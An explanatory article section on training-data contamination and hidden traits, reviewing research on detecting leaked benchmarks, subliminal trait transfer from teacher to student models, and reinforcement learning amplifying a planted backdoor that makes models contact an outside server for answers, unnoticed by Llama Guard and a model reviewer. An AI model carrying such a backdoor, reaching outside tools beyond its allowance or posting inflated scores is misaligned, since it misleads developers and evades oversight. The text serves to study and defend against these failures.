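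Outsiders usually can't search a developer's training data, so they look for traces in the finished model. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes one method, which relies on the questions in a benchmark having no natural order. If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones, it was probably trained on the benchmark file. This is a proper statistical test, but it misses questions that leaked one at a time or in reworded form.

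Reinforcement learning weakens many traces of contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a stronger model's solutions, either including or excluding solutions to half the questions in six benchmarks. They then applied GRPO using only clean problems. The last two columns show the chance that a detector ranks a random leaked question as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing.

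| | Score without leaks | Score with leaks | Best detector | Detector based on predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 38.4% | 47.2% | 89% | 75% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 40.5% | 45.6% | 80% | 61% |

The leak initially inflated the score by 8.8 points. After reinforcement learning on both models, the contaminated model still scored 5.0 points higher than the clean one, while both detectors had become worse. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points because they compare with the clean model before reinforcement learning. After a longer run of 156 steps, the detectors based on predictability performed close to chance.

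Clipping was again responsible for hiding the leaked solutions. When the researchers removed it from GRPO, the detector based on predictability lost 2 points instead of 14. Forgetting alone doesn't explain the effect, since further fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the solutions.

Leaks at the end of training can be almost undetectable, even immediately afterwards. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, already a reasoning model, on leaked solutions, and its average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. Most detectors did little better than chance, because the model had also become more confident on similar questions it had not been trained on.

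Test questions can also leak into reinforcement learning without their solutions, when a trainer rewards correct answers to them. In short runs, Wang and colleagues found that this made no significant difference to scores. It is hard to detect, because the training never asks the model to reproduce a fixed text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, ask the model to solve a problem, then show it its answer and ask for a different solution. At each token they measure the model's uncertainty,

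$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. If the uncertainty rises and falls in nearly the same pattern in both solutions, the model is probably stuck on a path that training rewarded.

This worked up to 30% better than earlier detectors, which were close to guessing. Some of the tests used freshly generated logic puzzles, so the signal can't have come from pretraining. However, a problem with only one sensible method could also look suspicious. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how the model's internal activity changes from layer to layer, and also reports better results than methods that use only the output.

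### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a clean set of correct solutions can change a student in ways the trainer didn't intend. One example is subliminal learning. In the original experiments, summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. The sequences contained no reference to cats, yet a student fine-tuned on them sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal or answered "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and others have seen it in small open models.

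The transfer occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and a small change $\delta$ gives the teacher its trait. On a prompt $x$, the teacher's output scores then differ from the student's by about $J_x\delta$, where $J_x$ lists how strongly each score depends on each weight. One small step of training the student to match those scores changes its weights by $\eta J_x^{\top}J_x\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The dot product of this change with the teacher's own change is

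$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x\, \delta\right) = \eta\,\|J_x\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

It is never negative, whatever the prompt is about. Copying the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, including along the part of the change that made the teacher like cats. The guarantee no longer holds for a student that starts from other weights, because its $J_x$ is different.

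The calculation doesn't show how strong the pull is, or whether it is enough to transfer a particular trait. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. If that is right, full fine-tuning may carry much less risk. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't test this explanation on the GPT models.

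Therefore, neither a correctness check nor a search for suspicious words is enough. It is safer to take solutions from a teacher that does not share the student's base model.

### Rare behaviour that ordinary training makes common

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen an unwanted habit that was too rare to notice before. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, studied versions of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 that had a planted tendency to send questions to an outside server. After fine-tuning, the models did this in 0 to 0.2% of answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning with clean problems and an unaltered reward, the rate rose to 40–98% on problems like those in training and 13–30% on other test questions.

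The server gave correct answers, so using it earned more reward than attempting the problem unaided. The increase in its use is ordinary sharpening. In one Qwen3-8B run, the recorded rate of use stayed at exactly zero for 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300.

Qwen's accuracy on unfamiliar questions also rose from about 10% to about 30%, and it used the server on about 20% of them. Answers from the server could account for nearly all of the gain. A team that looked only at the score might have thought the model had learned to reason better.

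Testing before reinforcement learning offers little protection, because a behaviour that occurs 0.2% of the time has a 37% chance of never appearing in 500 tests. Llama Guard, a program that screens for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 training transcripts, none of them for contacting the server. A language model that reviewed transcripts was right about only 1 of the 22 it flagged. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have caught the contact with the server, and a log of network connections would be even simpler.

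Training does not always amplify a habit. In a version of Qwen3-8B with a weaker tendency, the same 600 steps did not make the behaviour common. Lai and colleagues also expect training to leave a habit unchanged if it doesn't affect the reward, and to suppress it if it lowers the reward. A harmful habit can still spread by accompanying something useful. When the server's answers included a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer, Qwen's mentions of the brand on separate shopping questions rose from 7% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to repeat the advertisement but was still willing to contact the server. Trainers therefore need to repeat their safety tests after reinforcement learning, and to check what the model does as well as what it writes.

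### A clean test of new behaviour

A team that wants to show that supplied solutions taught a model a method it almost never used before should choose its test before training. If the team chooses the test afterwards, it may favour problems the trained model happens to do well on.

1. Generate the test problems and fix them. Software should draw them at random from a very large set of possibilities, after the base model's training has ended. This rules out the exact problems having been in the pretraining data, and it stops the team from adjusting the test later. The type of problem may still be familiar.

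2. Measure the base model at large $k$. This rules out the simplest alternative, that the model could already solve the problems now and then. The number of attempts should be close to the number that training will make, because a smaller test could miss successes that training would find. The team should also try several prompts, opening words and worked examples, so that a gain in formatting doesn't look like a new method.

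3. Record the source of every solution. The record should include who or what wrote it, which base model a teacher came from, and any documents or tools it used. This rules out nothing by itself, but without it nobody can trace a leak or tell whether teacher and student share an origin.

4. Filter the solutions against the fixed test, by wording and by meaning. This rules out most test answers that arrive with the solutions. To find out how many still get through, the team can hide known paraphrases in the data, much as Nemotron's developers tried their filter on more than 10,000 altered questions.

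5. Verify the solutions independently. This rules out most training on wrong solutions. A different checker should grade the final test, because a model that has learned to exploit one checker's mistakes would otherwise get credit for them.

6. Train a second copy of the base model on other correct solutions from the same source. They should match the first set in number, length and style, but not use the method in question. This rules out gains that come from the teacher's opening phrases, longer answers or hidden traits. If the base model scores 0%, the second copy 15% and the main model 40%, only 25 points can be due to the method. If reinforcement learning follows, both copies should get the same amount, and a third copy with random rewards would show how much any training at all improves the score.

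7. Test on problems whose structure does not appear in the supplied solutions, such as deeper combinations, or familiar tasks with a changed condition that makes the practised answer wrong. This rules out a memorised template. When the researchers behind *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran two models on altered versions of 89 programming tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Altered tasks can also be harder, so the base model and the second copy have to attempt them too.
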